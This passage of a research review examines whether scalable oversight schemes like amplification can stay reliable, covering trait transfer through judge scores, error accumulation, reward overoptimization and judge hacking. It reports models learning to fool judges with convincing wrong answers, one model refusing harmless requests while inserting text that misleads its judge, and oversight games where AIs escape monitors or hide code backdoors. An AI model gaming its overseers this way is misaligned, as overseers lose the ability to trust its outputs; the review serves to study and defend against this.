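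This complicates the case for correcting a model on its own drafts, which limits the spread of copying errors but can also pass on more of the teacher's unwanted traits. Amplification comes close to the conditions in which such traits pass most easily, because copies of the current model, M, help write the overseer's answers, and developers may well start the next model from M's weights. An overseer could write flawless answers and still pass on a trait of M that nobody had noticed. But Askin and colleagues also found that training a misaligned student on an aligned teacher restored the student's alignment.

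### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

In reward training, the student never reads anything the overseer wrote. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a hidden preference can pass through the scores alone.

The students were a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of invented words or of numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that the researchers had instructed or further trained to prefer one animal, such as elephants. It scored each list by how likely it would have been to write that list itself, and training made the student more likely to write the better-scoring lists.

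Training changes a student in many ways that have nothing to do with animals, so Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair started with the same weights and prompts, but the second student's judge preferred a different animal, such as tigers. After 80 steps, the researchers compared how far each student's preference between the two animals had moved. The changes common to both students varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the difference between them, and would have obscured that difference without the pairing.

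Kim and Choi tested every combination of two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, which made 48 settings. They excluded two because the student produced too few valid lists. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's, at a threshold where about one in twenty such findings should be false. An eighteenth setting narrowly missed that threshold. In the remaining 28, the effect may be absent or too small to detect.

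The effect was small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, which would turn an even choice into roughly 52 to 48. When the researchers sampled full answers in twelve of the settings, they found no statistically significant change in the students' choices after correcting for the number of tests.

To test the cause directly, the researchers had both judges score every list in two settings and removed only the difference between the two scores from the reward. The students' behaviour still changed as much in other respects, but the transfer disappeared. The preference had passed through incidental features of the lists. A judge that liked elephants gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with "elephant," and the animal in a judge's instructions also affected whether the judge favoured larger or smaller numbers.

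When the judge came from the other student's model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 settings. They also detected none in 16 tests with larger judges, some from the student's own family. These judges also scored lists differently depending on their preferred animal, but they favoured different lists, and rewarding those lists did not reliably change the student's preference.

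The researchers then tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. They trained 40 pairs of students in each of 12 settings. By the end of training, the student's disposition had moved detectably in six settings, but in two of these it had moved away from the judge's. In some Qwen settings, the choices implied by the student's probabilities also shifted, by at most about one percentage point.

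A model may therefore pick up a nearly ideal overseer's other preferences even when the overseer's verdicts are correct. An overseer that gives finely graded scores has to rank even equally good answers, and the ranking can depend on preferences that nobody intended to teach. The effect is slight over 80 steps, and an overseer that only passes or fails answers would reveal much less of such a ranking.

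Choosing a judge from another model family seems to reduce this hidden transfer, but it does not protect against blind spots like the one about former capitals, which passed to Llama from judges of several other families. In amplification, developers would also need a separate reason to trust assistants from another family, because Christiano's induction covers only assistants copied from the previous round's model.

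## Whether errors accumulate over repeated rounds

A trait that barely passes from one model to the next could still matter if every round added a little more of it. Amplification also uses many copies of the current model for each answer, so a failure that is rare in one copy becomes more common in the whole system. In 2016, Christiano wrote that this problem could be fatal to the idea of building a powerful, trustworthy AI out of weaker ones unless the process also corrected failures.

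### How combining copies multiplies failure

If an answer needs k sub-answers, each fails independently with probability e, and one failure spoils the answer, then the answer fails with probability 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ. For small e this is about ke. Distillation adds some new failures, with probability d, so the next model's failure rate is roughly

e′ = ke + d

Here, a copy fails only when it acts against the overseer's aims, for example by wording a contract clause so that the human will miss the clause's effect. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong cost estimate, doesn't count. Christiano pictured a nearly trustworthy model as a lottery that almost always produces a well-meaning assistant and very occasionally an adversary.

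Assuming that one failure always spoils the answer is pessimistic, because the human may catch some bad sub-answers. If the human catches a share c of them, k in the formula becomes k(1 − c). With ten sub-answers, failures stop multiplying once the human catches more than 90% of the bad ones, which is hard when the copy is trying to get them past the human.

### Reliability amplification

Engineers make computers reliable by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. If each run fails independently with probability e, two or more fail with probability about 3e². Christiano wanted to do the same with copies of a model and called this reliability amplification. A plain majority vote won't work for a task like drafting a lease, because three copies may each write a different good lease. In his version, three copies discuss the problem and each proposes an action. Each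 copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

The table below is illustrative and assumes ten sub-answers per question and a new distillation error of 0.001 in each round. With voting on each sub-answer, the formula becomes e′ = 3ke² + 0.001 if two good copies always outvote a bad one. The last column assumes that a fifth of all failures affect every copy at once.

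| Round | No voting | Voting, independent failures | Voting, one failure in five shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.00103 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.00103 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.00103 | 0.016 |
| 5 | more than 0.999 | 0.00103 | 0.039 |

(The last two figures without voting come from the exact formula, since ke is a poor approximation when e is large.)

Voting keeps the failure rate just above the distillation error only if that error is small enough. With ten sub-answers, the failure rate has no stable value if the distillation error exceeds about 0.8% per round. Even with an error of 0.1%, a single bad round that pushed the failure rate above 3.2% would start it growing again.

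Shared failures are a bigger problem because voting cannot remove them. If a share r of failures is common to all copies, each round multiplies them by kr, so errors grow again whenever kr exceeds 1, however small the distillation error. With ten sub-answers, this happens when more than 10% of failures are shared, and with the distillation error in the table, about 7% is enough. The copies all come from the same training, so a low r would be surprising. In Yue and Vance's experiments, even judges from different developers made many of the same errors about former capitals, although those were ordinary mistakes.

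Christiano's scheme also requires the good copies to recognise good proposals at least slightly better than chance. If one answer in 100 is bad and the copies cannot agree on which one, voting never brings the failure rate below 1%. The copies must also have roughly equal abilities, since one malicious superintelligence could talk two well-meaning humans into almost anything. For a long task, they need a shared plan that any of them can continue. Otherwise the group depends on the copy that thought of the chosen plan.

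Voting makes the system less capable because the copies spend time on discussion that they could have spent on the question. Amplification makes the system more capable but less reliable. The combination must improve both capability and reliability. If amplification makes failures ten times as common and a vote makes them a hundred times rarer, developers need one vote for every two amplifications, and the vote must reduce capability by less than the two amplifications increase it. Christiano found it plausible, though not certain, that some method would meet this condition.

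He thought reward training already had some of this protection because a model can still learn good behaviour from an overseer with random lapses, as DeepMind's researchers later argued too. But the model may learn it imperfectly, and amplification would then multiply the remaining failures.

### Inputs that defeat every copy

Some inputs may make every copy fail. Christiano's example is a clever argument that persuades a copy of him to sabotage the group, so showing it to ten copies would produce ten saboteurs. On inputs where each copy usually fails, majority voting makes failure slightly more likely. If each of three copies independently fails 60% of the time, at least two fail about 65% of the time.

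His answer is security amplification, which tries to make a group of copies harder to attack than any single copy. The group breaks each question into simpler ones until they can't be divided further. If the simplest argument that can corrupt one copy is more complex than these basic questions, the group can process such an argument without any copy seeing all of it. The developers then build groups out of groups, and the simplest successful attack becomes more complex each time. Ideally, it eventually becomes too complex for anyone to find.

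This needs a measure of complexity. Christiano suggested imagining a person who picks questions at random by any sensible method, including picking a question and then one of its sub-questions. The complexity of a question Q is −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that the person arrives at Q. Sub-questions tend to be simpler because many questions lead to the same one. For example, a question about the causes of the Great Depression and one about the effects of the Spanish flu could both lead to "When did this happen?" If a question splits into 16 parts, each part has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

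Developers could test part of the idea directly by having people read random questions. Ten people who each read one every 30 seconds would get through about two million a year. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would include none that could corrupt a careful, well-briefed overseer. He felt fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions, and he did not know at what number in between the assumption became unsafe.

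The drawback is that the group loses abilities that people cannot break into parts. A good translator works from a feel for the whole sentence. If no member may see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may have nothing better than a dictionary to rely on. Christiano accepted this loss as long as a large enough group of such limited members could still become arbitrarily capable in other ways, but he didn't know whether it could.

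### Chaining guarantees for imitation

A mathematical limit on how far each copy can stray would also stop failures from building up. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves such a limit for an imitator that asks for help. Unlike earlier guarantees, the proof covers situations that never restart, where one bad action can have permanent effects.

Their imitator keeps a list of possible models of the person it copies and weights each by how well it has predicted the person so far. Before each action, it gives every possible action the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to act instead. In an example about restaurant recommendations for a travel agency's fussy clients, plausible models gave one recommendation probabilities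 from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used 11%. Over 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 490 times per run, and no client left.

The central theorem limits the probability of any event that would have been very unlikely if the person had acted throughout, but the limit is extremely loose. Suppose a task has 100 steps with two possible actions at each, and the imitator initially gives the correct model a probability of one half. With a reasonable setting for how many models the imitator consults, the theorem only constrains events whose probability under the person has hundreds of zeros after the decimal point. Cohen and his co-authors thought much tighter limits were possible.

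When Cohen presented the result online, a commenter objected that amplification involves many imitations and that the model could drift further with each one. Cohen replied that the bounds should combine across rounds but would definitely grow. Another researcher compared extra rounds to a longer period of imitation and said developers could compensate by making the imitator more cautious, with limited downside.

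Chaining also makes it harder to satisfy the theorem's main assumption, that the correct model of the person is on the imitator's list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic even for one person. An amplified overseer does not meet this assumption or the similar one for learning from recordings. Asking for help should still be useful, since the overseer is available during each round of training, but nobody has proved a bound for the whole process.

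### A chain of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a sequence of overseers would succeed. In each of four games, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini":

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them by talking and voting.
- In Debate, a judge who hasn't read the source material listens to two debaters and decides who is right.
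- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI inside a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to prevent it, and a third model narrates the results.

The researchers had many language models play each other and gave each model separate Elo ratings as Guard and Houdini. They related these ratings to the models' general ability, measured by Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Skill at a game starts to rise once a model is capable enough to play and stops rising when there is nothing left to learn.

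To model repeated oversight, Engels and colleagues imagined a trusted Guard overseeing a slightly stronger Houdini. If the Guard wins, the stronger model becomes the next Guard, and so on up to the final Houdini. More steps mean a smaller gap at each one, but every step has to succeed. Their formula multiplies the chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Whether extra steps help depends on which side has the advantage when Guard and Houdini are equally capable. The following examples assume that ability counts equally for both sides. If the final Houdini is 1,000 points above the first Guard, and Guards have a 1,000-point advantage over equally capable Houdinis, a single step succeeds half the time and five steps succeed about 95% of the time. If the gap is 400 points and Guards have no such advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 6% and four steps less than 2%. Christiano's plan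 relies on the first case, because amplification is supposed to give the overseer the advantage.

Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames at a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game. The rates fall further for stronger Houdinis. The Debate rate is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

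These figures are not estimates of how often amplification would fail. The researchers simulated only single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. In a real chain, a model that got past one Guard would become the next Guard and might help its successor. Successive Guards might also share a blind spot, making a chain that passes one step more likely to pass the next. The Houdinis were ordinary models following instructions to deceive, and nobody trained a model on any Guard's verdicts. The Guards in the code and escape games also lacked the assistance that would make a judge an amplified overseer.

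### Generations that learn only from their predecessors

Experiments with several generations of real models show that small changes can accumulate, but don't always. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) give the clearest example of accumulation in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They gave a model one of 20 harmful requests, all of which it refused, together with an irrelevant cue such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". They then trained the model to respond the same way without the cue, and repeated the process with each updated model as the next teacher. The teacher was thus a very slightly amplified version of the student.

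With the cue "Excellent," compliance with a separate set of 440 harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3, both 14-billion-parameter models. Compliance rose less when the student wrote the training text itself. Praise from a simulated user instructed to accept refusals also raised Qwen3's compliance, to as much as 64%. Across six sizes of Qwen3, larger models changed more.

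The researchers suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of a reply and that each update adds to the change. The cue "Do not help with my request" pushed those words towards refusal and did not cause the harmful effect. Random harmless prompts didn't cause it either, but harmless prompts that the researchers selected to cause it did.

This is failure in Christiano's sense, or close to it, since the models came to do what their developers had trained them to refuse. Voting can't fix this kind of failure, because the change affects every copy of the new model. But the researchers reported results from the stage of training where each model complied most. They also updated the model after every prompt, so their rounds were far smaller than a round of amplification. No overseer checked the replies, and one who did would probably have noticed the change long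 before compliance reached 94%.

Inherited traits behaved differently in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of subliminal learning along chains of models. Of the seven traits studied, those that reached the first student faded slowly or held steady in later generations. In the rare runs where a trait became stronger, the model's writing got worse. A hidden trait can therefore last for several rounds without growing. Each generation in this study only copied the last, whereas the cue in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment acted again in every round.

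Training can also lose information. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), each of four new model generations trained only on medical records written by the previous one. The records came to cover a narrower range of conditions and became less reliable for diagnosis. Every generation started from the same original weights, so the losses must have been passed on through the text. A model's own judgments are not enough to stop this decline. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that training a model against its own judgments raised its pass rate without making it more accurate.

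### Voting and filtering between generations

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, came close to directly testing reliability amplification, though for ordinary mistakes. They trained small models on easy problems with correct answers. In each later round, a model answered slightly harder problems and then trained on its own answers and the original data.

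On some tasks this worked without any correction. Models that had learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written backwards, eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. But on numbers written the normal way, accuracy collapsed within ten rounds. The researchers call this an "error avalanche," in which wrong answers make the next model worse, so it produces even worse answers. Many of the wrong answers were too short. When the researchers discarded unusually short answers, accuracy stayed above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits.

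Multiplication needed voting, in which the researchers trained five models from different random starting points and kept only answers on which at least four agreed. For products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. After seven rounds without filtering, models got 13.7% of six-digit multiplications right. With voting and the length filter, they got nearly all of them right, and by round 31 they could multiply nine-digit numbers.

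On mazes, checking whether three models agreed worked about as well as checking the path with a program. The models evidently made different mistakes, which reliability amplification requires. Agreement is a useful check in arithmetic because each problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that err independently seldom agree. But copies of one language model that share a misleading argument might all agree on a wrong answer.

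Lee and colleagues also added errors on purpose. Errors that resembled the models' own, such as dropping a digit or being off by one, did more harm than random answers. Models tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five. Over time they became more likely to repeat the wrong answers they had trained on, but they could still generalise correctly to longer problems if the wrong answers were few enough.

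Filtering also helped when each student was larger than its teacher. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a chain of models learning strategy games ran from a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher to a 14-billion-parameter student. The largest student scored 38.1 when trained directly on the smallest teacher's answers. Passing answers along the chain without filtering did not cause a collapse, but it raised the score only to 39.1. With a filter that had learned when to trust each teacher, the score rose to 48.2.

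### Correction from outside

Fresh judgments from outside the loop can repair a learned stand-in for the overseer. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model for four rounds. In each round, they used a large reward model in place of human judges to compare pairs of the latest language model's answers. They trained a smaller stand-in on these comparisons, then trained the language model to score highly on it.

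After the first round, heavy training against the stand-in drove the true score below zero. Over later rounds, the gap between the stand-in's score and the true score shrank, especially when the stand-in learned from comparisons from every round rather than only the latest. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Restarting each round from the original model gave the most reliable results. When the researchers continued from the latest model instead, it did not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. By then its answers had become less varied, which leaves fewer distinct answers to reinforce. For amplification, this is a reason to keep the overseer's new judgments but not the previous model's weights, though restarting also discards useful training.

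Outside correction can help less as a model makes fewer new errors. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model proposed computer programs and predicted their output, then trained on the real output, which an interpreter produced by running the programs. All four lines of models improved in the first two generations. In the third, two improved again, one stayed level and one got worse. The model had mispredicted 89% of its own programs in the first generation but only 44% in the third, so more of its later training repeated what it had already learned. The interpreter was always right, so interpreter errors could not explain the slowdown.

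An amplified overseer will not always be right. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated training in which an outside verifier accepts or rejects each of the model's outputs. In one experiment, a model learned to draw digits from 500 real images, then trained on its own drawings for 40 rounds. Its digits became sharp with a verifier and degenerated without one.

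The researchers also proved, for a simple statistical model, that over many rounds the trained model moves towards the verifier's own best estimate, which they call its "knowledge center." Making the verifier stricter changes only how fast this happens. For example, suppose the fair rent for a flat is $1,000, but the verifier's estimate is $1,050. A model that starts at $900 improves at first as its estimate rises, then passes $1,000 and settles at $1,050. A model that starts at $980 ends up worse than it began.

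In this theory, errors stay bounded because the verifier does not change. In amplification, however, copies of the latest model help the overseer reach its verdicts, so an error the model learns in one round can change the standard used in the next.

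## What happens when a model is trained against an overseer that does not change

A model trained against an overseer that never changes may, with enough attempts, find whatever the overseer gets wrong. Hubinger distrusted reward training for this reason, and Christiano's hopes depended on copies whose mistakes training had not selected for getting past review.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

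Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments were too expensive, they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then optimized language models against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's score.

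They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the stand-in picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gold score R followed a different formula for each:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and that model's average score is set to zero. The coefficient α describes the initial gain from optimization, and β describes how fast that gain diminishes. Both depend on the optimization method and the stand-in.

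The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers gives a gold score of 0.83. The gold score peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. The stand-in's own score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

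Larger stand-ins had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before quality declined. More training data also helped, but the stand-ins were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but it exploited the stand-in about as much. Penalising KL divergence worked no better than stopping training early.

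The researchers traced the curves to different forms of Goodhart's law. Suppose the stand-in's score is the true score plus independent random noise. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for noise, and if the true score and the noise have equal variance, only half of the measured gain is a gain in the true score. Under standard assumptions about the noise, this slows the rise in the true score but never makes it fall. They attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the stand-in's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, and the stand-in may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the stand-in, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that are.

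The formula also suggests that training a new stand-in on fresh verdicts k times along the way would raise the final gold score by βd log k, provided that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. Retraining would reduce the decline, but not the share of the gain lost to random noise.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never identified a law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Developers therefore cannot use these formulas to calculate how many verdicts they need from an overseer.

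The gold model in these experiments is correct by definition, so the curves measure the gap between an overseer and its learned proxy. They cannot show what happens when the overseer makes mistakes.

### A disputed experiment with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect with human evaluators. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering rewards came from models of human judgment, one trained on evaluations of this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a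 program.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators spent at least as much effort on the trained models' work as on the untrained models' work, so carelessness did not explain the evaluators' errors. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

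Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the bugs may explain much of the size of the effect in the table, so later experiments with AI judges provide better evidence.

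### More convincing wrong answers

Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using the models' own verdicts in place of an answer key. For each problem, the model wrote four answers and accepted or rejected each one. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. A separate check against the correct answers played no part in training.

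The main experiment was artificial because Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and made it reply in a short fixed format, which kept it from solving most of the problems. After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%.

A simple identity connects these figures. If a is the model's accuracy, t the share of correct answers the judge accepts and f its false-positive rate, the pass rate is

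p = at + (1 − a)f

The table applies it to 1,000 answers, using Zhou's average accuracy over three runs and the judge's error rates from one of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 209 | 202 |
| Correct answers accepted | 201 (96.4%) | 195 (96.5%) |
| Wrong answers | 791 | 798 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 515 (65.1%) | 723 (90.6%) |
| All answers accepted | 716 | 918 |

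In the other two runs the judge accepted even more, which brings the average to 938. Nearly all of the increase comes from wrong answers.

Since the same model wrote and judged the answers, it might have only become a more lenient judge. To rule this out, Zhou had the untrained model judge answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, this fixed judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had become more convincing. They were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes, and had not become longer or more elaborate. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's error rate did not rise.

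The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so an accurate model has little room to inflate its score. When the model could write out its reasoning, it was right about 84% of the time on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 0.09. Even then, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Suppressing the model's reasoning is artificial, but a low success rate is realistic, because developers want amplified overseers for tasks on which models still often fail.

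The effect also appeared when the model could reason freely. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. Picking a program it accepted, rather than one at random, widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 0.20 to 0.59, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. However, when Zhou repeated the mathematics training with a Gemma model, only three of five runs showed the inflation.

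### Why more judges did not help

The wrong answers from Zhou's main experiment also fooled judges that were not used in training. The false-positive rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that had to be unanimous still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run, and 65% on average over three.

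Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, all three would accept only 12.5% of wrong answers. Because they respond to the same feature, all three accept about 36.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, all three accept about 73%.

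Training directly against the panel produced much the same result. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Solving the problem before judging

On these problems, Zhou found that the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when asked to recompute the answer. When the same 4-billion-parameter judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the model's answer the whole time. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, but seeing a proposed answer first had usually led it to agree.

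If the judge works independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on those problems, which is about 7% here. Zhou also used such a judge for training, this time hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The model didn't become more accurate, but its score no longer showed a false improvement.

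Committing to a solution first works only if the judge can solve the problem. In the coding test, it reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. The method also requires answers that can be compared exactly. Two good leases can differ in every sentence, so an overseer couldn't tell whether the model's lease is sound by comparing it with its own draft. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a list of criteria or tests in advance, but has not tried it.

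The result is encouraging for amplification in one respect, because an amplified overseer is supposed to be able to answer the question itself, using more resources than the model, and should do so before reading the model's answer. However, reward training is most attractive when the overseer can recognise good work but can't produce it, and in that case the overseer lacks the protection of having its own answer.

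### A stand-in that agreed with the overseer

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied Gao and colleagues' design to open-ended requests. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, was the gold-standard judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to stand in for it, using about 164,000 of its scores. Some of these stand-ins gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They then supplied the rewards for training language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

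Before that training, the researchers measured how well each stand-in agreed with the gold-standard judge on a fixed set of answers, using a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Stand-in | Agreement on fixed answers | Gold-standard score of the models it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early rise |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Fell after an early rise |
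| 4B, reasoning, trained only on final scores | 85.1 | Fell after an early rise |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The two 4-billion-parameter stand-ins differed by less than a point in agreement, but training with them had opposite results. The stand-in with the highest agreement was among those that failed. Almost every model eventually received close to the top score from its own stand-in, regardless of how the gold-standard judge rated it.

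Agreement on fixed answers was a poor guide because other models had produced those answers before this training began. A stand-in can match the overseer on nearly all of them and still misjudge answers that had not yet been produced and that training then makes common. Larger stand-ins without reasoning delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either.

Models trained against the stand-ins that reasoned improved slowly under the gold-standard judge for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. This looked like a solution until the researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these models and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It declined harmless requests and added text that misled the judge into treating the refusals as correct. The gold-standard judge gave these answers high scores, and rewriting its instructions to warn against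 the trick didn't help.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which, like gpt-oss-120b, is an OpenAI model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, placing it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Models trained from the other two starting points did not transfer as well.

This is the more worrying half of the study if the overseer is nearly ideal. Better stand-ins closed the gap between their verdicts and those of the overseer, the gold-standard judge. But the overseer had a weakness, and the model learned to exploit it without training on the overseer's verdicts. An experimenter who looked only at the overseer's scores would have reported a success. The stand-ins may have picked up the overseer's weaknesses along with its strengths by learning its reasoning, although Liu and colleagues did not test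 this.

### Does it help if the overseer is more capable?

Christiano's plan keeps the overseer more capable than the model, and Zhu argued that a weaker model couldn't get a harmful plan past a thorough check. If so, reward hacking should depend on the capability gap between the overseer and the model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether this gap or the judge's own quality matters more.

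Wang trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, in 12 pairings with fixed judges. The models wrote out their solutions, unlike in Zhou's main experiment, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning. Wang measured a judge's quality as the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each judge's threshold was set so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. Six of the pairings show the pattern:

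| Model | Judge | Judge quality | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 33% to 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 33% to 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% to 33% |
| 0.5B | OLMo 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 33% to 21% |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.808 | 36% | 78% | 61% to 59% |
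| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.873 | 22% | 54% | 61% to 61% |

No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points at any stage. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct answers, rather than the judges' rewards, raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards caused its lack of progress. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers, perhaps because training was too short.

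Training fooled better judges less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 pairings. The correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily be zero. Wang also compared two pairings chosen in advance. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the 1.5-billion-parameter one. If the gap determined how quickly a judge failed, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long. Instead, its ability to reject wrong answers halved after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge.

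Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, because the measure of the gap includes the judge's quality. Wang also tried a judge smaller than its model and saw no sign that this made matters worse. But that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did, and the judge it was compared with already accepted almost everything. Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments found more hacking when the judge was weaker than the model. A judge's size alone doesn't predict how much training will degrade it, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost between 37% and 85% of their initial ability to reject wrong answers, depending on the model family.

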